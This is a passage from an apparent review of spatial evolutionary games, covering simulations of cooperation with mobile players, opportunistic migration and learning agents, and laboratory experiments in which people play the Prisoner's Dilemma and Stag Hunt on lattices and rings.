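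Under copy-the-best, the boundary was the same for all three starts. A 2 × 3 block of cooperators starts to grow if T − S is below 5/3, because its middle players have five cooperating neighbours, as at a straight front. A random start with 10,000 players, one third of them cooperators, contains about 27 such blocks on average. The rule fails if cooperators are so rare that no block forms. If only one player in a hundred cooperates, the expected number of blocks on the same lattice is about one in 50 million.

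### Changing payoffs and language-model players

Recent simulations have let the payoffs change. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) make them depend on how many players cooperate. If everyone cooperates, the ordinary payoffs apply. If everyone defects, the environment is so degraded that the payoffs swap, and a cooperator receives what a defector would ordinarily get and vice versa. In between, the payoffs are an average of the two, weighted by the share x of cooperators.

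The swap multiplies the usual payoff difference between cooperators and defectors by 2x − 1, where x is the share of cooperators. This reverses the incentives when x is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators then gain when they are in the minority and lose when they are in the majority, so the population settles at one half from any mixed start. The sample Stag Hunt still reaches full cooperation from a start above its tipping point of 0.6, but from a lower start it settles at one half instead of full defection.

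Of the three dilemmas, only the Stag Hunt can reach full cooperation, as in the ordinary games. Chen and colleagues also simulated the game on a lattice, and the results matched the equation for a well-mixed population.

Other researchers have replaced the update rule with a language model. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities play the three games on regular networks, partly rewired networks and networks with hubs. Regular networks produced the highest cooperation in all three games. In a separate set of Hawk-Dove simulations, cooperation averaged 53 per cent but varied widely between runs.

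The gain in Hawk-Dove conflicts with the results for proportional imitation but not with those for copy-the-best. These agents follow neither rule explicitly. The paper suggests, but only as a guess, that high clustering on the regular networks helps cooperators form stable groups. The networks also differ in how much the number of neighbours varies between players, so the comparison cannot show that clustering is the cause.

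## Computer simulations in which players move

On a full lattice, players always keep the same neighbours. If some sites are empty, players can move into them and change partners. Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013), in *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how movement may let cooperators escape from defectors and form groups, or may help defectors reach those groups and exploit them. Very fast movement also brings a population close to a well-mixed one, in which cooperators die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

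Early models emphasized that movement can harm cooperation. In the early 1990s, Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson, and separately Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, studied cooperators who stay put and retaliate against defectors. Mobile defectors could invade such a population because they avoided retaliation by moving on to new victims. These models had no lattice, and when researchers let players move on one, cooperation often rose.

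### Random movement on a lattice with empty sites

Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon (2007), in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, gave their players the simplest possible way of moving. They placed equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random on a 100 × 100 lattice and left some sites empty. The density is the share of sites that hold a player. They used T = 1.4 and S = 0, on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove. In every step:

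1. Each player plays with whoever occupies its four neighbouring sites and adds up the results.
2. All players apply copy-the-best at the same time.
3. Each player picks one of its four neighbouring sites at random and, if the site is empty, moves there with probability m, the mobility.

Without movement, 52 per cent of players ended up cooperating at a density of 0.9, and 20 per cent at 0.7. Empty sites can protect cooperators by blocking the waves of switching that would otherwise cross the lattice. At very low density, isolated groups containing only cooperators survive because no defector can reach them.

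Movement removes this second protection. At low density, any mobility m above zero led to full defection, because wandering defectors found the small groups of cooperators. Over a broad range of intermediate densities, cooperators did better with m = 0.1 than on the static lattice, and they did best at a density of about 0.75. At a density of 0.7, cooperators died out once m exceeded about 0.33, and with m = 1 there were fewer cooperators than without movement at every density. Where cooperators survived, they coexisted with defectors, so the population never reached full cooperation.

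Vainstein and Arenzon (2014), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, explain how groups of cooperators survive among moving defectors. A cooperator on the flat edge of a group has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. A defector who arrives at the edge has one cooperating neighbour and scores 1.4, so it switches to cooperation. Cooperators who wander off the edge tend to become defectors, but the group survives if they leave slowly or if the surrounding sites are too crowded for them to leave. At very low mobility, cooperation begins at a density of about 0.59, the percolation threshold of the square lattice, above which the occupied sites form a connected path from one side to the other.

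### Moving before or after copying

Vainstein and colleagues also reversed the last two steps, so that players moved after playing but before copying. Cooperators then did much better. With T = 1.4, S = 0 and m = 1, everyone cooperated at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73.

When players move before they copy, a defector can end up copying a cooperator. Suppose two neighbouring cooperators each score 1 from the other, and one of them then moves next to a defector who scored 0 because it had no cooperating neighbours. The defector compares the two scores and copies the cooperator. When players copy before they move, a defector next to a cooperator has just played with it and scored at least 1.4, so the cooperator switches instead.

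Moving before copying can also hurt cooperators. A defector who has just exploited a cooperator carries a score of 1.4 to its new site, and a lone cooperator there, with a score of 0, copies it. Vainstein and Arenzon counted encounters early in their runs and found that those that create cooperators became more common than those that create defectors at a density of about 0.18, where the population changed from full defection to full cooperation. Above a density of 0.73, most players have several neighbours, and defectors with three cooperating neighbours outscore the cooperators at the edges of groups, as they do on a full lattice.

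When players move before they copy, even two cooperators can take over a population of defectors. The chance of this was very small with almost no mobility and rose as mobility increased, except at densities so high that hardly anyone could move.

The order matters because movement and copying happen at similar rates in these models. If players copy many times between moves, the model behaves almost as if they never moved. If they move many times between copies, the population approaches a well-mixed one, as long as there is room to move.

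### Random movement in the three games

Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2009) extended the model to all three games in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*. They used lattices of 100 × 100 to 500 × 500 sites, again started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and averaged over at least 100 runs per setting.

In the Stag Hunt simulations, T was fixed at 0.9, close to the border with the Prisoner's Dilemma, and S varied. Players copied before they moved, which is the less favourable order for cooperators. With m = 1 and a dense lattice, everyone cooperated at every negative value of S in the comparison, even though cooperation is risk-dominant at T = 0.9 only if S is above −0.1. At S = −0.5, a well-mixed population needs more than 83 per cent cooperators at the start to reach full cooperation, but the moving players reached it from 50 per cent.

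Movement raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt at densities of about 0.7 and above. At low densities, it destroyed the small groups of cooperators that survive when nobody moves, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The scores may explain why movement helps so much on a dense lattice. A single defector among cooperators on a full lattice scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Its neighbours score 3 + S, which is less, so the defector does not switch. The neighbours do not switch either, because each of them also sees a cooperator who scores 4. If the defector moves to a site with two cooperating neighbours and two empty sites, it scores only 1.8. It then copies a neighbour that has three other cooperators beside it if 3 + S > 1.8, or S > −1.2, which is true throughout the Stag Hunt square. Movement keeps putting stray defectors in new neighbourhoods, and in some of these they switch to cooperating.

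In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depended on whether players copied or moved first. When they copied first, cooperators died out at T = 1.4 whenever S was below −0.2, at every density and every mobility above zero that Sicardi and colleagues tried. When they moved first, some intermediate densities gave full or nearly full cooperation even at S = −2.5, far outside the Prisoner's Dilemma square. The penalty for meeting a defector matters less when players move first because some cooperators have met none. Two cooperators with no other neighbours each score 1 whatever the value of S, and can convert defectors after moving.

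In **Hawk-Dove**, a lattice with empty sites and moving players often had more cooperators than a well-mixed population, except at high densities. A full static lattice often lacks this benefit. At T = 1.4 with four neighbours, for example, it has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population if S is above about 0.24. Some Hawk-Dove games reached full cooperation at a density of 0.5 even when players copied first, and more did so when players moved first. A higher S makes cooperating more profitable, but it did not always increase cooperation in Hawk-Dove. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation rose with S throughout.

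Players in these simulations make no mistakes, so a choice that has died out never comes back. Full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove therefore means only that the last defector has disappeared. In these two games, cooperators would copy a new defector among them, as they would on a full static lattice, but in the Stag Hunt they would not.

### Random movement in continuous space

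Players on a lattice can move only into empty sites, so density limits how far they can travel. In *Effects of mobility in a population of prisoner's dilemma players*, Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009) removed this constraint by putting 1,000 players on a continuous plane. All players move at the same speed v and choose a new random direction at every step. Each player then plays with everyone within a distance of 1 and revises its choice by proportional imitation. The game again has S = 0.

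If players move at all, every run ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The outcome depends on speed (v), temptation (T) and density. At T = 1.1 and a density of 1.3 players per unit area, which gives each player about four neighbours, every run at low speed ended in full cooperation. The share of such runs fell as speed rose and reached zero at a v of about 0.05, a twentieth of the playing distance per step. Cooperation never survived when v was above about 0.1 or T was above about 1.3.

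Cooperators did best at densities between 0.9 and 3, or roughly three to nine neighbours each. Players in sparser populations met too rarely to form groups. Neighbourhoods in denser populations resembled a well-mixed population, and cooperation disappeared at a density of about 7, or 22 neighbours. The share of cooperators hardly changed for long periods before it suddenly rose or fell.

Antonioni, Tomassini and Buesser (2014), in *Random Diffusion and Cooperation in Continuous Two-Dimensional Space*, studied all three games on a plane. When everyone moved at the same constant speed, cooperation could evolve under copy-the-best. Under a rule based on payoff differences, moving players cooperated no more than players who stood still at random positions. By contrast, Meloni and colleagues found full cooperation under such a rule, but only for slow players and a small temptation on the border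 of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Antonioni and his co-authors also let players slow down sharply as their number of neighbours grew, so that crowds formed and stayed together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced stable clusters made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Cooperation did not spread through the population as it had at constant speed.

### Moving towards success

Cooperators can find each other by moving if players can judge where they would earn more. Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, studied such players on a 49 × 49 lattice. Each player calculates what it would earn from its four neighbours at every empty site up to M rows and columns away. It moves to the best site if it would earn more there than at its present one, and then copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour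 earned more than it did.

Helbing and Yu made the conditions hard for cooperators. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, which gives T = 1.33 and S = −0.11 after scaling. In 5 per cent of cases, a player ignored its neighbours and chose at random, defecting 95 per cent of the time. In some runs, a further 5 per cent of players jumped to random empty sites.

With half the sites empty and M = 5, players who both copied and moved formed groups of cooperators with a few defectors at their edges. When players copied but did not move, almost all ended up defecting. When they moved but did not copy, they formed groups that soon stopped changing, and the number of cooperators changed only through random choices.

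One set of runs began with a single defector in the middle of a round group of 481 players. Without movement, defection spread to the edge of the group. With movement, it spread at first, but cooperators close enough to the edge moved away. The group split into several smaller ones, with defectors on their borders. Many of these defectors then switched to cooperation because the cooperators inside had more neighbours and earned more.

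Another set of runs began with defectors only and included random choices and random jumps. In each step, a cooperator was about twenty times more likely to become a defector by chance than a defector was to become a cooperator. In one run defection prevailed for almost 20,000 steps. Then a few neighbouring players happened to cooperate at once, their group attracted others, and a large majority soon cooperated. All 50 runs ended with a high level of cooperation, though some took much longer than others. More random choice sometimes sped up the change, which often came in fewer than 200 steps when players ignored their neighbours 10 or 20 per cent of the time.

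Helbing and Yu explain that cooperators group together because they gain from being neighbours. Two neighbouring cooperators earn 2R between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn T + S, which is less in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector's attraction to cooperators is one-sided. Cooperators became the majority but never the whole population, because random choices kept producing defectors. The study covered the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove but not the Stag Hunt.

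Cooperators can sometimes stay ahead of defectors without judging sites. In Ichinose and colleagues' model, players inherit both the rate and the direction of their movement, with small mutations. Groups of cooperators grew and moved together in one direction until mutant defectors appeared among them, followed them and nearly wiped them out. New groups of cooperators then arose by mutation, restarting the cycle. Without mutation between cooperation and defection, the chase did not occur. Of 100 such runs, 89 ended with cooperators multiplying without limit and 11 with the whole population extinct. This model too covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

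### Opportunistic migration over the whole plane

Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni (2013), in *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, applied the idea of Helbing and Yu to all four squares of the payoff plane, varying T and S in steps of 0.1. They placed 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, at random on a lattice with half its sites empty, and ran each game 50 times. In each round, 1,000 randomly chosen players acted one after another. Each run went through 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the next 50.

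They also varied two distances independently, which Helbing and Yu had not done. The playing radius determines which players meet, and the movement radius determines how far a player can go in one move. Each could be 1.5, 3 or 5 lattice steps, which gives 8, 28 or 80 sites around a player.

A player who gets a turn either moves or revises its choice, each with probability one half. To move, it draws 20 sites at random within its movement radius and calculates the score its current choice would earn at each unoccupied one. It moves to the best of these, or stays if its current site is better. To revise its choice, it uses copy-the-best in one set of runs and the Fermi rule in another.

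Under copy-the-best with a playing radius of 1.5, the whole Stag Hunt square reached full cooperation, whatever the movement radius. In the Prisoner's Dilemma square, cooperation averaged 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 for movement radii of 1.5, 3 and 5. These averages are higher than on a full static lattice and far higher than in a well-mixed population, where cooperation is zero. Average cooperation in Hawk-Dove changed little.

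Results were almost the same when players tried one site per move instead of 20. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was slightly higher with one site, at 0.41, 0.36 and 0.33 for the three movement radii. More trials made populations settle faster, but only up to about four trials per move. This matters for any real application because exploring uses animals' energy and people's time.

Buesser and colleagues also ran simulations at densities of 0.2 and 0.8. Cooperation at low S fell steadily as density rose, more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. Sicardi and colleagues had found the opposite effect of density in the Stag Hunt with random movement. Players who move at random need a crowded lattice to have cooperating neighbours at all, but players who look for good sites find each other even on a sparse lattice, where there are fewer defectors around their groups.

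### Why a larger playing radius hurts

With playing radii of 3 and 5, cooperation progressively disappeared from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt was still much higher than in a well-mixed population, but by a smaller margin. Buesser and colleagues explain the loss of cooperation using a 3 × 3 block of cooperators, surrounded for simplicity by defectors on a full lattice.

With a playing radius of 1.5, the cooperator at the centre of the block has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8. The highest-scoring defectors, just outside the middle of each side, score 3T. This is less than 8 in all four squares, so the block survives. It grows if T − S is below 5/3, the same condition under which a straight front advances on a full static lattice.

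With a radius of 3, each player has 28 neighbours. All nine cooperators are within reach of one another, so each has 8 cooperating and 20 defecting neighbours and scores 8 + 20S. The best-placed defector now reaches seven of the nine cooperators and scores 7T. The block grows if

8 + 20S > 7T,

and collapses if the inequality is the other way round. The sample games show how much harder this is for cooperators.

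| Sample game | Cooperator against defector, radius 3 | Part of the square where the block grows, radius 1.5 | Same, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (T = 0.6, S = −0.6) | −4 against 4.2 | 94 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.4, S = −0.4) | 0 against 9.8 | 22 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Hawk-Dove (T = 1.4, S = 0.4) | 16 against 9.8 | 94 per cent | 87 per cent |

The wider radius adds 20 defectors to each cooperator's neighbourhood but no cooperators, because the block has only nine members. In the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, each added defector lowers the cooperator's score.

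Large groups of cooperators do not have this problem. Beside a long straight front, a defector with a playing radius of 3 has 11 cooperating neighbours and scores 11T. It can see a cooperator in the third row behind the front, who has 27 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour and scores 27 + S. Because 27 + S is higher than 11T in every game in the four squares, the defector switches to cooperation and the front advances. This agrees with the results for copy-the-best on Ellison's ring, where wide neighbourhoods favour the payoff-dominant choice once a large enough group exists. A wide playing radius therefore hurts cooperators mainly while their groups are small. The simulations pass through this stage because they begin with cooperators scattered at random.

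### Opportunistic movement under the Fermi rule

Full cooperation throughout the Stag Hunt square depends on the copy-the-best rule. When Buesser and colleagues used the Fermi rule with β = 1 instead, the Prisoner's Dilemma returned to full defection, and cooperation in the Stag Hunt square averaged almost 50 per cent, as in a well-mixed population that starts evenly split. Searching for better sites brought no visible benefit.

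Helbing and Yu had reported that their conclusions held when they changed the update rule. The two models differ in several ways, including the number of neighbours and how thoroughly players search, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Whatever the cause, purposeful movement does not guarantee cooperation when players copy a random neighbour and respond strongly to payoffs.

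When copying was nearly random (β = 0.01) and the playing radius was 1.5, cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent over the whole payoff plane, for every movement radius. Even a Prisoner's Dilemma in the middle of its square, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, reached full cooperation. Lowering β to 0.001 extended the gains. The other games now did as well as the Stag Hunt.

In that Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector among eight cooperators scores 12, and a cooperator beside it with seven cooperating neighbours scores 6.5. If the cooperator compares scores with the defector, it copies the defector 99.6 per cent of the time at β = 1, but only 51 per cent at β = 0.01. At the lower value, payoffs hardly affect copying, but they still affect movement because players continue to choose the best site they find.

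Buesser and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. Cooperators gather, because each earns more beside other cooperators. Defectors follow the cooperators and not one another, since two defectors earn nothing together.
2. Defectors inside a group cannot take it over. Copying is almost a coin toss, so their number only fluctuates.
3. Defectors at the border have few neighbours, and those neighbours are mostly cooperators. They therefore tend to switch to cooperation, and the group grows.
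4. Defectors inside the group eventually reach the border and switch as well.

The third step works because almost random copying favours players with many neighbours. Take a defector whose only neighbour is a cooperator with five neighbours. Whenever the defector revises its choice, it compares itself with that cooperator and switches about half the time. The cooperator compares itself with the defector in only one revision in five, so it switches to defection in about one revision in ten. Movement gives cooperators more neighbours, and copying then spreads cooperation even though it almost ignores scores.

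This is the authors' hypothesis. They did check whether the results depend on two defectors earning exactly nothing (P = 0). Setting P to 0.2 or −0.2 gave similar results, with slightly less cooperation at 0.2. The playing radius still mattered, with smaller gains at a radius of 3 and even smaller gains at 5.

When players on a full static lattice copy each other almost at random under the Fermi rule, the boundary in the Stag Hunt is the same as in a well-mixed population, because payoffs affect only copying. With opportunistic movement, payoffs also affect who has neighbours and how many. Cooperators can benefit from this in every game, so the difference between the games disappears.

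### Learning players and other recent models

Recent work on moving players has mostly dealt with games other than the Stag Hunt. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (Yao, Xu and Cooney, 2025) studies Hawk-Dove in a row of patches that can each hold many players. Payoffs determine births and deaths, so the size of the population can change. If players move at random and hawks move faster than doves, the two separate into regions of higher and lower density, and both the population and the average payoff rise. If players instead move towards patches with higher payoffs, patterns form when doves are better at this than hawks, but the average payoff then falls below that of a well-mixed population.

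Li, Ge and Shi (2026), in *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources*, studied a game other than these three, in which players compete for a fixed resource by making a low or high effort. They found that the outcome depends on whether players can move, but hardly on the rate of movement. Their descriptions are inconsistent about whether movement increases or reduces the share of high-effort players. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) covers games that whole groups play together.

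Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed update rule with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each player keeps a table of estimated values for cooperating and defecting, with separate estimates depending on which it did last. It usually takes the action with the highest value, occasionally takes a random one, and then adjusts that action's value according to its score. The players occupy some of the sites on a 100 × 100 lattice, where each site has four neighbours. The game is the border case with S = 0 and T between 1 and 2.

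In the first version, players could only cooperate or defect and stayed in place. Cooperation increased as the lattice became emptier, partly because isolated players earn nothing either way and choose at random. It also survived at high T. Mangold and colleagues explain that defection earns nothing once everyone defects, so players have no reason to prefer it. This explanation requires S to equal P. If S were below zero, cooperating among defectors would earn a negative payoff, and players could learn to avoid it.

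When players could also choose to step to a random empty site, cooperation changed little. It was lowest when moves rarely succeeded or the lattice was almost full. Cooperators who tried to move but could not were easy to exploit, so their neighbours learned to defect.

In another version of the simulation, players chose between copying the neighbour with the highest payoff and moving, instead of between cooperating and defecting, with T set at 1.4. Cooperation disappeared at almost all densities and mobilities. It survived when players moved slowly and the density was near the percolation threshold of 0.59, because cooperators then formed groups that resisted defectors. Players in these groups mostly learned to copy, while defectors mostly learned to move. Vainstein and colleagues found a similar peak in cooperation with fixed rules, whereas the players here decided when to copy and when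 to move.

A third action, doing nothing, made the groups more robust. Players who neither copied nor moved settled around those who copied and shielded them from high-scoring defectors, whom they would otherwise have copied. The inactive players earned more from cooperating neighbours than they would have alone. With this third action, cooperation also appeared at densities somewhat below the percolation threshold, where it had died out when players could only copy or move. Faster players still tended to defect.

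## Laboratory experiments with people in fixed positions

In simulations, programmers choose the rules that players follow, so researchers have linked volunteers through computers into virtual lattices, rings and other networks to see which rules people use and whether cooperation spreads. Each volunteer usually makes one choice per round, which applies to every neighbour, without knowing who the neighbours are. The screens typically show the two choices as colours or shapes to avoid the word "cooperate".

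In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of these populations started with a majority of cooperators and drifted towards defection. In the Stag Hunt, some reached nearly full cooperation and others full defection. The payoffs and people's first-round choices seem to have mattered more than the shape of the network.

### Random pairs and changing games

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, measured how often people cooperate across the payoff plane without a network. At a games festival in Barcelona, 541 visitors each played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet. The software drew a new anonymous partner and a new game for each round. R was always 10 points and P was always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. After scaling, T runs from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, the same range that Roca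 and colleagues simulated. Points earned tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers.

The participants made 8,366 decisions. They cooperated 29 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 per cent in Hawk-Dove, 46 per cent in the Stag Hunt and 80 per cent in Harmony, each with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The equilibria would give averages of 0, 50, 50 and 100 per cent respectively.

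Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to group people by their four cooperation rates, without defining the types in advance. This produced five groups. The table gives the rule that best describes each group, and its two bottom rows compare the cooperation these rules would produce with what people actually did.

| Type | Share of people | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Hawk-Dove | Harmony |
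|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | D | D | D | C only if S is at least T |
| Pessimists | 21% | D | D | C | C |
| Optimists | 20% | D | C | D | C |
| Trustful | 17% | C | C | C | C |
| Undefined | 12% | C half the time | C half the time | C half the time | C half the time |
| Cooperation if everyone kept to type | | 23% | 43% | 44% | 79% |
| Cooperation observed | | 29% | 46% | 40% | 80% |

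Optimists aim for the highest payoff and ignore the risk of missing it, so they cooperate whenever R is above T. Pessimists pick the choice with the better worst case, so they cooperate whenever S is above P. The envious avoid earning less than their partner, even when this means earning fewer points. Cooperation levels were similar in the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove because there were about as many optimists, who cooperate only in the Stag Hunt, as pessimists, who cooperate only in Hawk-Dove.

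So people who meet a stranger once are not especially cooperative in the Stag Hunt. If a well-mixed population started with 46 per cent cooperators in every Stag Hunt and followed the replicator equation, it would reach full cooperation in about 43 per cent of the square and full defection in the rest. In the experiment, cooperation in the Stag Hunt showed no trend over the rounds, but participants had little chance to adjust to one another because each round brought a new game and a new partner. Cooperation fell slightly over the rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove.

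### The Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, came as close as they could to Nowak and May's simulations. They put 169 engineering students on a 13 × 13 lattice with opposite edges joined, so each had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives T = 1.43 and S = 0, on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

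The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which they changed positions after every round, and finally 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours. In the first phase, cooperation began above 50 per cent and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. In the second phase, it stayed around 20 per cent. In the third, it started at 32 per cent and soon fell to about the same level. Players evidently hoped at first to build up cooperation with lasting neighbours, but the lattice did not help them keep it.

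When Grujić and colleagues simulated players who copy their best-paid neighbour, on the same lattice with the same payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the start, and never near the 20 per cent they saw in people. More than 70 per cent of the students' decisions matched the choice of their best-paid neighbour, but with only two choices many matches arise by chance, and shuffling the students' positions in the data produced just as many. In a questionnaire afterwards, no one reported having copied the best neighbour.

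The students responded instead to both their own last move and how many of their neighbours had cooperated. In the final phase, players who had just cooperated did so again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and more often as that number rose. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and became slightly less likely to as more neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. Economists already knew of conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good if others do, but had not reported the dependence on a person's own last move.

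This behaviour gradually breaks up clusters of cooperators from the inside. Occasionally a player surrounded by cooperators defects, and is then unlikely to cooperate again, because defectors are, if anything, less inclined to cooperate when many of their neighbours do.

Not every player was a moody conditional cooperator. In the first phase, Grujić and colleagues counted 125 conditional cooperators, 41 people who always or mostly defected, and 3 who always or mostly cooperated. By the last phase the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. A simulation with this mixture of types reproduced the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings, while one in which everybody followed the average rule reproduced only the level of cooperation. All the types earned about the same, which may be why they coexisted.

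### Fixed against changing neighbours

In the Madrid experiment the same people played with fixed and with changing neighbours, so what they learnt in one phase could affect the next. Arne Traulsen and colleagues had avoided this problem by using separate groups, and *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses their data. The 400 players were in groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice where every player had four neighbours. Fifteen groups kept their positions for all 25 rounds, and ten changed positions after every round. They played a donation game with a benefit three times the cost, which gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

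Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and fell in both kinds of group, with no significant difference between them. Median earnings were 15.4 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.0 euros with changing ones. Players who had cooperated were again more likely to continue if many neighbours had cooperated, and players who had defected were less likely to switch.

This happened even when the next round would bring new neighbours. In the Madrid experiment, by contrast, conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation in the reshuffled phase. Grujić and colleagues concluded in 2010 that conditional cooperation was a form of reciprocity towards particular neighbours. The results from the separate groups suggest that at least some people respond to the general level of cooperation they have just seen, whether or not they will meet the same players again.

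The 2012 analysis also found that players copied successful neighbours slightly more often than expected by chance. They switched choices more often when the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice had out-earned them by more. But they also switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. When Grujić and colleagues added this random switching to simulations of copy-the-best, clusters of cooperators could not form, and cooperation was no higher on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, even with many more players than in the experiment. Without random switching, clusters formed and the lattice increased cooperation.

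*Do people imitate when making decisions* (2020) tested copying directly. Its participants also played the Prisoner's Dilemma on 4 × 4 lattices for 50 rounds. In one treatment they saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and in the other only the choices. Participants who saw earnings did imitate more successful neighbours, and they did so more strongly when the difference in earnings was greater. Whether people copy success therefore depends partly on what an experimenter shows them. But copying does not by itself favour cooperation if the most successful neighbour is nearly always a defector, as in the 2012 data.

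### A lattice of 625 and a network with hubs

Clusters of cooperators may need more room than 16 or 169 players provide. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues therefore ran the game with 1,229 final-year pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, all online at the same time (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2012). They assigned 625 pupils to a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where each player had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were 7, 10, 0 and 0, as in the Madrid experiment.

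Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks over 51 rounds. It started at about 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent. In a further 59 rounds with reshuffled neighbours, it was low from the start. In the network with hubs, how often pupils cooperated did not clearly depend on how many neighbours they had, though there were too few hubs to measure this precisely.

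The moody pattern appeared on both networks, and the earnings differences that pupils saw around them did not predict their choices. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that a network has little effect if people respond to their neighbours' actions and ignore their neighbours' earnings. Both experiments with payoffs of 7 and 10 support this, since players could see those earnings but did not use them.

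The test was less direct for the network with hubs, because the pupils saw earnings adjusted for the number of neighbours. This was meant to keep them from guessing who was a hub, but it also hid the high total payoffs that lead simulated players to copy hubs.

### When a fixed ring did stabilise cooperation

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021), a review, offers several reasons why fixed networks increase cooperation more among simulated players than among real ones. People may cooperate when others do, regardless of payoffs, or learn from others that free-riding earns more. The first cooperators may be too few or badly placed. Experimenters may have set the benefit of cooperation too low relative to its cost.

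Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the last of these explanations in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They started from the rule that, under death–birth updating, cooperation spreads only if the benefit–cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k. They placed players on a ring, with k/2 neighbours on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points for each neighbour, and each neighbour received b points. Players then saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

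In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds in rings of about eight, with two neighbours each. The benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. When neighbours were fixed, cooperation stayed high and did not decline significantly. When positions were reshuffled every round, cooperation fell, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than with fixed neighbours.

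The second experiment took place online with 1,163 people, in groups of about 24, over 15 rounds. Rand and colleagues combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, giving nine kinds of fixed ring. The ratio exceeded the number of neighbours in three of them: 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and 6 with four. On these rings cooperation levelled off after an initial fall, while on the other six it kept falling. The difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for the ratio. When they reshuffled the players, cooperation declined even if the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

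Cooperators also ended up next to each other, but only where the condition held. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators on the rings where cooperation declined, but not where it was stable. Even where cooperation was stable, it was far from full, with no more than about 60 per cent of players cooperating in the last round of any online treatment.

The rule b/c > k comes from a model in which players copy neighbours in proportion to their success, which people do not reliably do. Rand and colleagues suggest another reason the rule might work for people. If b > kc, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour earns more than someone in a group where nobody cooperates. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, for example, a cooperator spends 20 points and gets 60 from one cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours and b/c = 4, a cooperator spends 60 points and gets only 40 from one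 cooperating neighbour. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

Reciprocity could contribute to the same pattern. A player who stops cooperating punishes all neighbours at once, including those who cooperated, so retaliation becomes less targeted as k grows. Reshuffling removes both the clusters and the chance to reciprocate, so it cannot separate their effects. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play with the same neighbours cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation declined in many experiments where people played repeatedly with the same neighbours.

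### Comparing the conditions

The rule explains much of the earlier disappointing results. For a Prisoner's Dilemma that is not a donation game, the equivalent of the benefit–cost ratio, with scaled payoffs, is (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1). With T = 1.43 and S = 0, this is 5.67.

| Experiment | Players in a network | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | from above 50% to about 20% |
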